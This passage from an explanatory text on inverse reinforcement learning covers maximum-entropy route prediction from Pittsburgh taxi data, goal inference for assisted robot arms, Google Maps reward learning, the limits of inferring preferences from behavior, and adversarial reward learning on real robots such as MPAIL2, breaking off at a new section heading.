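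In the pickup task, on a four-by-four grid, more than 150,000 machines fit the three-step histories. With up to 250 chosen queries per added step, all 15 trials had found the right machine by 12 steps, while random queries had made almost no progress by 20. In the patrol task, chosen queries narrowed 1,152 candidates to 36 by 13 steps in 97 percent of trials, while random queries still left 378 on average. Those 36 candidates were the same machine with its nodes and labels named differently, so any of them would work. Choosing the queries also cut the memory needed for the pairs from 24.76 gigabytes to 0.15 and halved the running time.

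The program could look up the exact probability of each action after any history it chose, which it could not do with a human teacher. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from recordings instead. Their method finds only the nodes, arrows and labels. A separate round of inverse reinforcement learning has to find the rewards on the arrows, and many sets of rewards can fit the behavior there too.

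## Inferring preferences and destinations from taxi routes

Taxi drivers know their city well, but they do not always take the best route, and two of them may drive the same trip differently. Apart from trivial rewards, such as zero everywhere, there may be no reward function that makes all their routes optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) therefore looks for a reward that makes the recorded routes likely. The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks.

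### Noisy rationality

Noisy rationality is the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The erring demonstrator in the three-cell corridor behaved this way, one move at a time. Ziebart and colleagues applied the assumption to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(*w* · *f*(path)) / *Z*

Here *f*(path) lists the feature counts of a path, such as its miles of highway and its number of left turns, and *w* holds the weight of each feature. Driving takes time and fuel, so the weights are typically negative. *Z* is the sum of exp(*w* · *f*) over all the paths the driver could have taken to the same destination, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely. A path whose reward is 1 lower than another's is 37 percent as likely, and one whose reward is 3 lower is 5 percent as likely.

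The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Abbeel and Ng had matched the expert's feature expectations, but many mixtures of policies can do that. Ziebart and colleagues also required a match with the drivers' average feature counts, *f̃*. Among all the probability distributions that match, they chose the one with the largest entropy,

−Σ P(path) log P(path)

Entropy is largest when the probability is spread as evenly as possible, so this choice adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. Solving the problem with one Lagrange multiplier per feature gives log P(path) = *w* · *f*(path) + constant, which is the same exponential formula with the multipliers as the weights *w*.

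### Demonstrated counts minus expected counts

To find the weights, the program makes the recorded paths as probable as it can. For trips with the same start and end, their average log probability is

*L*(*w*) = *w* · *f̃* − log *Z*

The first term has the gradient *f̃*. The gradient of log *Z* is

(1/*Z*) Σ *f*(path) exp(*w* · *f*(path)) = Σ P(path) *f*(path)

which is the average feature count under the model. Subtracting gives

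∇*L* = *f̃* − Σ P(path) *f*(path)

Each weight moves by the demonstrated count minus the expected count. If the drivers made fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down.

Suppose one route is four miles long with no left turns, and another is three miles long with three left turns. With weights of −1 per mile and −0.5 per left turn, their rewards are −4 and −4.5, and the model gives the first route a probability of 62 percent. The model's expected averages are therefore 3.62 miles and 1.13 left turns. If the drivers took the first route on 80 percent of trips, they averaged 3.8 miles and 0.6 left turns, so the gradient is 0.18 for miles and −0.53 for left turns. Moving each weight by half of its gradient gives −0.91 and −0.77, and the first route's probability rises to 80 percent.

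Other weights would fit these trips equally well, because only the difference between the two rewards matters. Trips elsewhere in the city with other combinations of miles and turns narrow down the possible weights.

On a road network, where each turn leads where the driver expects, this search cannot get stuck on a second-best solution. At the maximum, the model's expected counts equal the demonstrated ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. The model's routes earn the same average reward as the drivers' routes, whatever weights the drivers have.

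The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so the program cannot list them all to compute the expected counts. It uses two passes through the network instead:

1. It works backwards from the destination. For each road segment, it adds up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there, reusing the sums for the segments that follow.
2. At each junction, it sets the probability of a turn to that turn's share of the sum.
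3. It works forwards from the start, passing probability along these turns, and records how often the model visits each segment.

Multiplying the visits by each segment's features gives the expected counts.

### Predicting routes through Pittsburgh

The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The 22 features described each segment's road type, speed and number of lanes, and whether the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right at each junction. The weights did not depend on the destination, so trips to anywhere in the city could help determine them.

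The researchers matched the GPS readings to roads and cut them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, then trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 for testing. To save time, they compared each route only with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives.

The program then had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and end. Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with three others:

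- The fastest-route model uses only the speed of each road and learns nothing from the drivers.
- Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than the alternatives by a clear margin. It gives no probabilities.
- The action-based model applies noisy rationality to one turn at a time. The probability of a turn depends on the best route available after it.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
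|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, by margins that were statistically significant but modest. Speed limits alone predicted nearly three quarters of the distance, and learning from the drivers added about six percentage points. The gain is clearer in probability, where a difference of 1.06 in average log probability makes a typical real route about 2.9 times as likely.

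Ziebart and colleagues explain the maximum-entropy model's advantage over the action-based model with three equally good routes from A to B. Two of them share their first road and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The action-based model divides the probability at the first junction, so the third route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. On the way back, the split comes at a different point, so the same three routes can get different probabilities. In a real road network, this can make the best route less likely than a worse one.

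When converted into seconds, the learned weights added a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every extra road segment regardless of its length, which counted against routes made up of many short streets. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short abstract on the same project, add that the recommended routes used some of the cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. But the model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers and all times of day.

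### Guessing the destination

A model that predicts routes from destinations can also predict destinations from partial routes. Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the trip begins. In the taxi model, the likelihood of the path so far is proportional to

(sum of exp(reward) over paths from here to the goal) / (sum of exp(reward) over paths from the start to the goal)

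The backward pass already computes both sums. The reward collected so far cancels out because it is the same for every goal.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this with five destinations around the city and a prior taken from the training trips. In one example, a driver heading west was very unlikely to be going to any of the three eastern destinations, because the route was a poor way to reach them. The route was equally sensible for either of the two western destinations, so their relative probabilities depended mostly on the prior.

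The same reasoning works for a robot arm. Nobody can add up all the possible movements of an arm with many joints, but the cheapest movement is often a good enough substitute for the whole sum. The likelihood of the path so far is then approximately

exp(−spent − remaining) / exp(−direct)

where "spent" is the effort used so far, "remaining" is the least effort needed to reach the goal from here, and "direct" is the least effort that was needed from the start.

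Suppose a hand has spent 3 units of effort. Cup A is now 4 units away and was 6 from the start. Cup B is 8 away and was 8 from the start. With equal priors, the scores are

A: exp(−3 − 4 + 6) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.368

B: exp(−3 − 8 + 8) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.050

and the probability of A is 0.368/(0.368 + 0.050) ≈ 0.88. The hand would be making a detour of 1 unit if it were going to A, and of 3 if it were going to B.

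The probability of A also depends on the prior, and falls to 0.45 if the person reaches for B nine times as often as A. It depends too on how reliably the person avoids wasted effort. A factor β, which multiplies all the efforts, represents this reliability. Under equal priors, the probability of A is 0.98 for a more careful person with β = 2, and 0.73 with β = 0.5.

### How people guess goals

Cognitive scientists use the same calculation to study how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call it inverse planning because it works backwards from somebody's actions to the goals that would explain them. They showed 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and paused the animation at various points so the participants could rate how likely each goal was.

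In some mazes, the wall between the dot and the goals had a gap. When the dot went around the wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that was easiest to reach through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same movement did not make that goal seem less likely. The inverse planning model predicts this difference because the gap changes the most efficient route.

Baker and colleagues compared three models, each assuming a different kind of goal, with a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been earlier. In a third, 23 people watched a dot reach its goal from several starting points and predicted its path from a new one. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

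| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single kind of goal fits all three experiments. People allowed for a change of mind when judging one path, but when a dot repeatedly detoured through the same spot from different starting points, they inferred that the spot was a subgoal. The rule based on the latest move does nearly as well as the best model on current goals. It fails mainly when the latest move is consistent with two goals and the earlier path favors one of them.

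The participants were told that the dots were intelligent aliens moving toward goals, so they did not have to work out whether the movement had a purpose. The high correlations are good evidence that people interpret simple movements much as the model does, but they do not show that people's guesses about real behavior are correct.

### Reaching for the predicted object

In shared control, a person and a robot steer the same arm. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, used the cup formula to predict which object an operator wants. The robot then blends the operator's command *U* with its own planned movement *P*:

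next position = (1 − α)*U* + α*P*

α ranges from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction.

Eight students used their own arm movements, tracked by a camera system, to control a robot arm and try to grasp one of two objects on a table. Each student used a timid mode, in which the robot never took over completely, and an aggressive mode, in which it took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. In some trials, the researchers gave the robot the correct target. In others, they had it assume that the operator wanted the nearest object, although the target was always the farther one.

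Tasks in the study took about 28 seconds overall, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds on average. The aggressive mode was faster when the task was hard and the robot was right, but much slower when the robot was wrong. From these results, Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode saves time overall if the robot is wrong less than 16 percent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had eight people and a few arrangements of objects. People mostly preferred the faster mode, although some preferred the timid mode on easy tasks because they felt more in control.

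The researchers then used both the formula and the nearest-object rule to predict the target from the recorded movements. The formula identified the correct object for much more of each movement. The target was never the nearest object, which put the simpler rule at a disadvantage, but the researchers calculate that the formula would still do better if the target were sometimes the nearest.

If one object is directly behind another, the formula counts a slight swerve more heavily against the near object, so the robot may wrongly predict the far one. The formula also assumes that operators prefer short movements, but some moved one joint at a time. A later journal paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

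A robot can also help before it knows the goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the robot choose actions that would keep the expected remaining cost low across all possible goals. If two cups stand side by side, for example, moving toward both helps whichever one the person wants. People finished tasks faster and with less input than with a standard method that predicts one goal and then blends the person's input with the robot's action toward it. Their ratings were mixed because some disliked losing control.

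All these predictions assume that people steer an assisted arm the same way as an unassisted one. Aronson and Short, in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, point out that operators see the robot act unexpectedly and may change how they steer to get the result they want. Dragan and Srinivasa had seen people quickly push against the robot's movement when it headed for the wrong object, a useful reaction because a program could detect it.

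Work from 2026 addresses several of these problems:

- *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) presents a controller that uses the probabilities of all the goals and learns goal inference and assistance together. The benefit was largest in complex scenes with ambiguous goals.
- *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system that keeps the two apart. It outputs probabilities for the possible grasps, which different assistance methods could then use.
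- *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that operators often keep steering after the robot has identified the goal, because they cannot tell that it has. The proposed robot moves in a way that makes its guess obvious.
- *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) drops the fixed list of goals. The system uses a language model and a particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate goals and reweights them as evidence comes in. In a study with 12 people, it inferred goals more accurately than CASPER, a competing system. The robot started with no stored skills, so people had to do the whole task themselves the first time.

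### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes and colleagues (2023) later applied inverse reinforcement learning to a far larger network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, training a reward on 110 million trips over a worldwide road network with 200 million states. Learning a reward has a practical advantage here over learning a policy, because the program can compute the reward of every road segment once, store it, and use a fast route search for any start and destination. With a policy, the program would have to work out each turn of each trip separately.

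For driving worldwide, the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6 percent of test trips. The baseline, which chose the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched on 42.8 percent. The relative gain was about 16 percent for driving and about 24 percent for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which were tested in a smaller region.

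The researchers also compared inference methods on driving in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7 percent of trips. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for two kinds of reward. One is a weighted sum of road features, and the other combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Inference method | Weighted sum | Network plus adjustments |
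|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Action-based | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The action-based and maximum entropy versions of noisy rationality were almost equally accurate, so the flaw that Ziebart and colleagues identified had little effect on finding the best route. Allowing for noise improved accuracy by about three percentage points over maximum margin, and a more flexible reward improved it by nearly five.

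Google used the receding-horizon method worldwide. It treats the driver as noisily rational for the next ten steps and assumes the driver takes the single best route after that. It trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest it may also describe people better, because people might weigh many options nearby and only approximate the rest of the trip.

The separate adjustments sometimes corrected the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private property, with a high penalty, because of a gate that never closes. Because people drove through anyway, the program learned an adjustment that canceled the penalty. This improves the route, but the adjustment reflects the fact that the gate stays open rather than a driver preference.

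The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some routes may reflect the app's suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes, but they acknowledge that the program will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

Newer methods let the reward vary with the circumstances of a trip. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) argues that most learned models of route choice still do not try to infer how undesirable each road seems to an individual driver.

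### Preference or mistake?

Suppose a driver never takes a shortcut that would save three minutes. They may dislike the shortcut, or they may not know about it. If each minute of driving reduces the reward by 1 unit, a noisy rationality model gives the slower route a probability of about 5 percent. The probability of choosing it 20 times in a row by random error is below one in 10²⁶. A program that assumes errors are random will therefore infer that the driver dislikes something about the shortcut.

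Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns the reward into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behavior is enough to prove this.

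More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the program knows what the person would do in every situation. Cao and colleagues could use a second environment to narrow down the reward because they assumed they knew how the demonstrator made choices. Without that assumption, a robot that acts on an inferred reward could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

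Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Several absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces these routes whatever the reward is.
- The driver wants to make exactly the turns they make, and the planner picks the turn with the highest immediate reward.
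- The driver wants to avoid exactly the turns they make, and the planner picks the turn with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the driver's behavior and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behavior, because anyone with the reward and the planner can compute the behavior from them.

A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on measuring length in a reasonable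 programming language.

Their result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Given any sensible explanation of a person's behavior, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The behavior is identical and the program is barely longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish the person's preferences from their exact opposite.

The route scores remain valid despite the objection, because they measure how well a model predicts behavior, and all the competing explanations predict the same routes. The objection matters when a robot should do better than the person it learned from. For example, a navigation app should show the shortcut to a driver who has never heard of it, but not to one who hates it.

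### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, but they conclude that a program needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The program cannot learn these from behavior alone.

One approach assumes that people make particular kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This works only for biases the researchers thought to include. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method promising, although it still assumes that people are close to noisily rational.

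Another idea is that many apparent biases are sensible ways of saving mental effort. A program could then assume that people make the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely difficult to apply and assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The participants in the maze experiments seem to have made such assumptions, since they expected the dots to take efficient routes and usually to keep the same goal. A robot could use these assumptions too, but human judgments about rationality vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

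Evidence from inside the decision process could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better.

If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what the variables in her code stood for could read it to find out whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. If Alice were human, someone would have to work out what the signals in her brain stand for.

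## Learning a reward and a skill together on a real robot

The taxi program could work out which routes its reward favored because it had a map of every road. A robot arm pushing a block has no comparable model of how the block will slide and tip, so it has to practice to find out what behavior a trial reward leads to.

Adversarial reward learning combines the practice and the inference in one loop:

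1. The robot attempts the task with its current skill.
2. A reward network adjusts its scores so that the demonstrations score higher than the robot's attempts.
3. The robot adjusts its behavior to raise its own score, and the loop repeats.

If the arm swings past the block, the network learns to give that a low score. The arm then learns to touch the block but knocks it sideways, and the network lowers the score for that too. Ideally the loop ends when the attempts look just like the demonstrations. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's driving program, which solved a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round, the adversarial loop makes small, alternating adjustments to the network and the arm's policy, and the network can learn its own features.

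### Three earlier methods

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, started from the taxi program's maximum-entropy model. They estimated the behavior it predicts from the robot's own attempts, giving each attempt the weight

*w* = exp(−cost)/*q*

where *q* is the probability that the robot's controller would produce that attempt. Dividing by *q* stops the controller's habits from counting as preferences. The controller improved alongside the cost, so its attempts became more informative. With 25 to 30 kinesthetic demonstrations per task, a real PR2 robot learned to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. The researchers had first tried to write a cost for the plate by hand, and the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked one.

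Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether a robot that only needs to imitate should learn a cost function. They trained a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability *D* that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert. The learner uses log *D* as a temporary cost, which falls as its behavior becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. A simulated humanoid matched its expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, while behavior cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance. But the method needed about as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

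A successful learner leaves the discriminator at 0.5 everywhere, so it is useless as a reward afterwards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a reward into the discriminator:

*D* = exp(*f*)/(exp(*f*) + π(*u* | *x*))

*f* = *g*(*x*) + γ*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)

In this version, *D* is the probability that the behavior came from the expert. The function *g* is the reward to keep. The *h* terms have the form of potential-based reward shaping, so they can capture the part of the score that depends on the training environment.

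All three methods used either the demonstrator's actions or demonstrations on the robot's own arm. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes how Torabi and colleagues adapted Ho and Ermon's approach to recordings without actions by comparing only the changes from one state to the next.

### Why real robots struggled

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) write in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* that methods that learn a reward and a skill together could take thousands of attempts. One reason is that the reward keeps changing, so a policy trained under one version may do badly under the next and need more practice.

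Many versions also train the reward only on the robot's latest attempts. This wastes data and drops old mistakes from the comparison, so the scores of those mistakes can rise again. Once the latest attempts match the demonstrations, both have the same average score under any reward. An earlier version of *Planning from Observation and Interaction*, by Han, Shen and colleagues, notes that a reward trained this way converges to a meaningless constant.

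The same group had previously replaced the policy with a planner. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) applied this idea to real-world navigation, using one or a few demonstrations that contained no actions. That system, MPAIL, needed a model supplied in advance and a great deal of training in simulation. Its successor, MPAIL2, learns to handle objects on a real arm without either.

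### The reward objective

MPAIL2 receives camera images and joint readings from the demonstrations, but no actions or rewards. An encoder, which is another network, compresses each observation into a latent state *z*, a list of 512 numbers. The reward *r*(*z*, *z*′) scores the change from one latent state to the next. Training looks for the reward that maximizes

E_demonstrations[*r*(*z*, *z*′)] − E_attempts[*r*(*z*, *z*′)] − β · GP

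The first term is the average score of the demonstrated changes. The second is the average score of changes from all the robot's past attempts. These include its earliest failures, so the two averages can still differ after the robot has become good at the task.

With only these two terms, the network could widen the gap forever by multiplying every score by a larger number. The third term, called a gradient penalty, prevents this:

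GP = E[(‖∇*r*‖ − 1)²]

The gradient ∇*r* measures how steeply the score changes as the latent states change. The program computes it at random points between demonstrations and attempts, and penalizes any steepness other than 1. Suppose the demonstrations and attempts are 0.2 apart along a single direction, and the score rises with slope *s* between them. With the researchers' penalty weight β of 0.1, the objective is 0.2*s* − 0.1(*s* − 1)², which is largest at *s* = 2 because above that slope the penalty grows faster than the difference in scores.

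### A world model and a planner

The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. It learns from the robot's own practice, which includes actions, unlike the demonstrations. The encoder trains together with the world model, and the reward doesn't influence either. The reward network therefore has to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's attempts using information that also helps predict the next state.

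At every step, the planner uses the world model to try out actions before the arm moves:

1. It generates 512 sequences of seven actions. About 5 percent come from a policy network and the rest are random.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads. The planner adds up the predicted rewards, plus a value network's estimate of the rewards that would follow.
3. It takes the 64 best sequences and generates new ones around their weighted average. It does this for five rounds.
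4. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again, about ten times a second.

When the reward changes, the planner can use the new version at once, whereas a policy would first have to retrain.

### Results on two real arms

Han and colleagues completed more than 96 training runs on real robot arms, all starting from untrained networks. For each task, they trained each method three times with different random seeds and ran about 50 test trials across the three runs. The tasks were pushing a block past a line, picking up a block and placing it past a line, and putting a mug on a plate. The mug and the plate both started in random places. People gave 10 demonstrations for each block task and 15 for the mug task.

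The researchers compared MPAIL2 with a version that had no planner and acted directly on its policy. They also tested behavior cloning and a reinforcement learning method called RLPD. Both received the demonstrators' actions, and RLPD also received a reward. The results table gives success rates in percent. "Best" is the most successful version saved during training, and "last" is the final one. In the video-only test, the demonstrations were images from one fixed camera beside the table.

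| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner, best | No planner, last | Behavior cloning | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 100 | 62 | 64 | 34 | 94 | 0 |
| Pick-and-place | 82 | 68 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Mug on plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Block pushing, video only | 63 | 59 | 29 | 26 | 26 | 0 |

MPAIL2 reached 82 percent success at pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including the time people spent resetting the block. The cloned policy often missed the block and finished the movement with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about ten minutes of training it began to go back and retry the grasp, which nobody had demonstrated.

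Facebook AI's *Teaching AI to manipulate objects using visual demos* had already reported a real robot that inferred a reward from visual demonstrations using a learned model of its environment. Han and colleagues claim, more narrowly, to be the first to learn visual manipulation this way with no pretrained parts.

### What the comparisons leave out

RLPD's scores of zero are weak evidence for comparing inferred rewards with stated ones. In pick-and-place, its reward depended on a person labeling progress, and the arm never touched the block, so it rarely received any reward. In block pushing, it received a reward at every step, equal to the negative sum of the gripper's distance from the block and the block's distance from the line. It still failed, even when the researchers doubled its practice to 300 episodes.

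However, an adversarial method that was otherwise much like RLPD, with no world model or planner, also scored zero on every real task, although it did learn to reach for the block. Most of MPAIL2's advantage over RLPD therefore seems to come from the world model and planner. Han and colleagues did not test those components with a handwritten reward, which would have separated their effect from that of the learned reward. They describe their result as a comparison with limited practice. RLPD was the second-best method in simulated block pushing when it received exact positions instead of images.

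Behavior cloning had a disadvantage too, because it could not use the practice time. The ten block-pushing demonstrations contain 1,451 transitions, or less than three minutes at ten actions a second. An operator could have recorded many more in 40 minutes. MPAIL2 is partly meant to avoid that labor, but the results do not show that practice is a better use of the time than recording more demonstrations.

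### Choosing the best checkpoint

During training, the program saved a checkpoint, a copy of all its networks, every ten episodes. The researchers tested the checkpoints afterwards and used success labels to pick the best. The robot never trained on those labels, but a user without them would not know when to stop training.

Reporting the highest score among several checkpoints also overstates the robot's true success rate, unless the researchers test the winning checkpoint again on fresh trials. If they tested ten checkpoints 17 times each, and every checkpoint had a true success rate of 70 percent, the best of the ten would score about 86 percent on average through luck alone.

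Comparing the last checkpoints avoids this problem. There, MPAIL2 is far ahead of behavior cloning at pick-and-place, 68 percent to 12, about equal at putting the mug on the plate, and well behind at block pushing, 62 percent to 94. The pick-and-place result is therefore solid, but the claim that MPAIL2 outperforms behavior cloning in general depends on choosing when to stop training.

### Removing one part at a time

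The planner made a large difference on every real task, as the table shows. To test whether old attempts helped, the researchers trained the reward, value and policy networks only on recent ones, keeping the planner and world model. In simulated block pushing with exact positions, the final success rate fell from 88 to 36 percent. With images instead of positions, this version hardly ever succeeded.

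When the reward and value networks also influenced the encoder, as in a well-known planning method with a fixed reward, the average number of successes during training dropped from 244 to 100. In four of five simulated runs, the encoder mapped the demonstrations to nearly a single point for part of the training, so the reward could no longer distinguish them from the robot's attempts.

The planner helped most while the reward was still changing. In simulated block pushing from images, Han and colleagues tested the same checkpoints with the planner and with the policy alone. After 200 rounds of training, the success rate was 70 percent with the planner and 36 percent with the policy alone. After 500 rounds, it was 34 percent with the planner and 63 percent with the policy alone. The exact size of the reversal is doubtful, because the full system succeeded 73 percent of the time after 500 rounds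 in the main evaluation of the same task. But the result suggests that a robot could switch to the policy alone once the reward stops changing.

### What carried over to a new task

After the arm had learned to push or place a block in one direction, the researchers taught it the opposite direction, starting from its existing networks. In block pushing, the arm reached its best result, 90 percent, after 20 minutes, while starting from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88 percent. In pick-and-place, the best result was 94 percent with the existing networks and 53 percent from scratch.

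The benefit of transfer had mostly disappeared by the last checkpoint. Pick-and-place ended at 47 percent with transfer and 43 percent without, and block pushing ended at 64 percent with transfer and 80 percent without. Transfer made the arm learn faster and reach a higher peak at pick-and-place, but it did not reliably improve the final result. Earlier training mostly hurt behavior cloning and the version without a planner. Without a planner, for example, the best block-pushing result was 14 percent with transfer and 53 percent from scratch.

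The researchers then repeated the transfer with only the encoder and world model, replacing the reward, value and policy networks with untrained ones. The arm did about as well as it had with the full transfer. Apparently, the useful knowledge was what blocks look like to the camera and how they move. The old reward contributed little, as expected, since it favored pushing the block the wrong way.

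### A goal or a training signal?

If the goal is to get the block past the line, a push that goes wrong and recovers is as good as a clean one, but the learned reward may not treat them equally. Han and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability in block pushing. The demonstrators never had to recover a tipping block, but the robot often did. As training continued, the reward may have become so specific to the demonstrations that it penalized useful recoveries. Their planner experiment suggests a different cause for the late decline in simulation, because the reward in that experiment agreed with the true outcomes as well as it had earlier.

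The reward also depends on this robot's particular mistakes. Suppose an arm learns to carry a cup without ever spilling. The reward network then gets no direct evidence that a spill should score low, so a clumsier robot trained with the finished reward might spill without scoring lower. The reward's form doesn't prevent this either, because *r*(*z*, *z*′) can depend on the next state and so can include potential shaping, which Fu and colleagues had tried to separate out.

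There is some evidence that the reward tracks the task. On the real arm, episodes in which the block ended closer to the goal received higher rewards. But untrained reward networks showed correlations about as strong, positive or negative at random, because almost any function of the camera image changes as the block moves across the table. Training reliably got the direction right, but the strength of the correlation doesn't show that the reward learned the task. In simulation, the reward's ranking of late episodes had a correlation of 0.27 with their true ranking. A reward based on the robot's actions had a correlation of zero on late episodes, although it led to just as many successes.

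A more direct test is to freeze a finished reward and use it to train a new policy under changed conditions. Han and colleagues do not report such a test, but Finn and colleagues did earlier. In the almond-pouring task, they moved the cup. The robot succeeded 84.7 percent of the time when it learned the cost and the policy together for the new position, but 34 percent of the time when it trained a new policy with a cost it had already learned. Finn and colleagues concluded that the costs for complex skills explained the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the cost. For the simpler plate task, the finished cost worked every time.

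Fu and colleagues had more success in simulation. They learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the learned reward held fixed, the altered ant learned to turn around and crawl, and scored 130. A policy copied from the original ant scored −59, and training with the true reward gave 316. Their learned reward depended only on the current state, and their proof that such a reward transfers assumes that the true reward also depends only on the current state.

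MPAIL2's reward is therefore better described as a training signal than as a statement of the goal. It was enough to train one arm on one task, but each new direction needed its own demonstrations and more reward training. The video-only demonstrations also showed the robot itself, so the system has not yet been tested on inferring a goal from demonstrations by a different body. Han and colleagues suggest adding a reward model trained in advance on other data, but they leave open whether the robot would still learn as well from its own practice.

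## General-purpose reward models and how they misread a scene

MPAIL2 has to learn a new reward for every task. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead each trained a single reward model on recordings of many robots and tasks. Such a model takes a video of an attempt and an instruction such as "put the cup on the coaster", and scores the attempt even if its training data did not include that task. Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large numbers of images and texts to answer questions about pictures.

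The instruction states the goal in words, so the model no longer has to infer the task, but it does have to learn from its training recordings what progress toward a stated goal looks like.

### Putting shuffled frames in order

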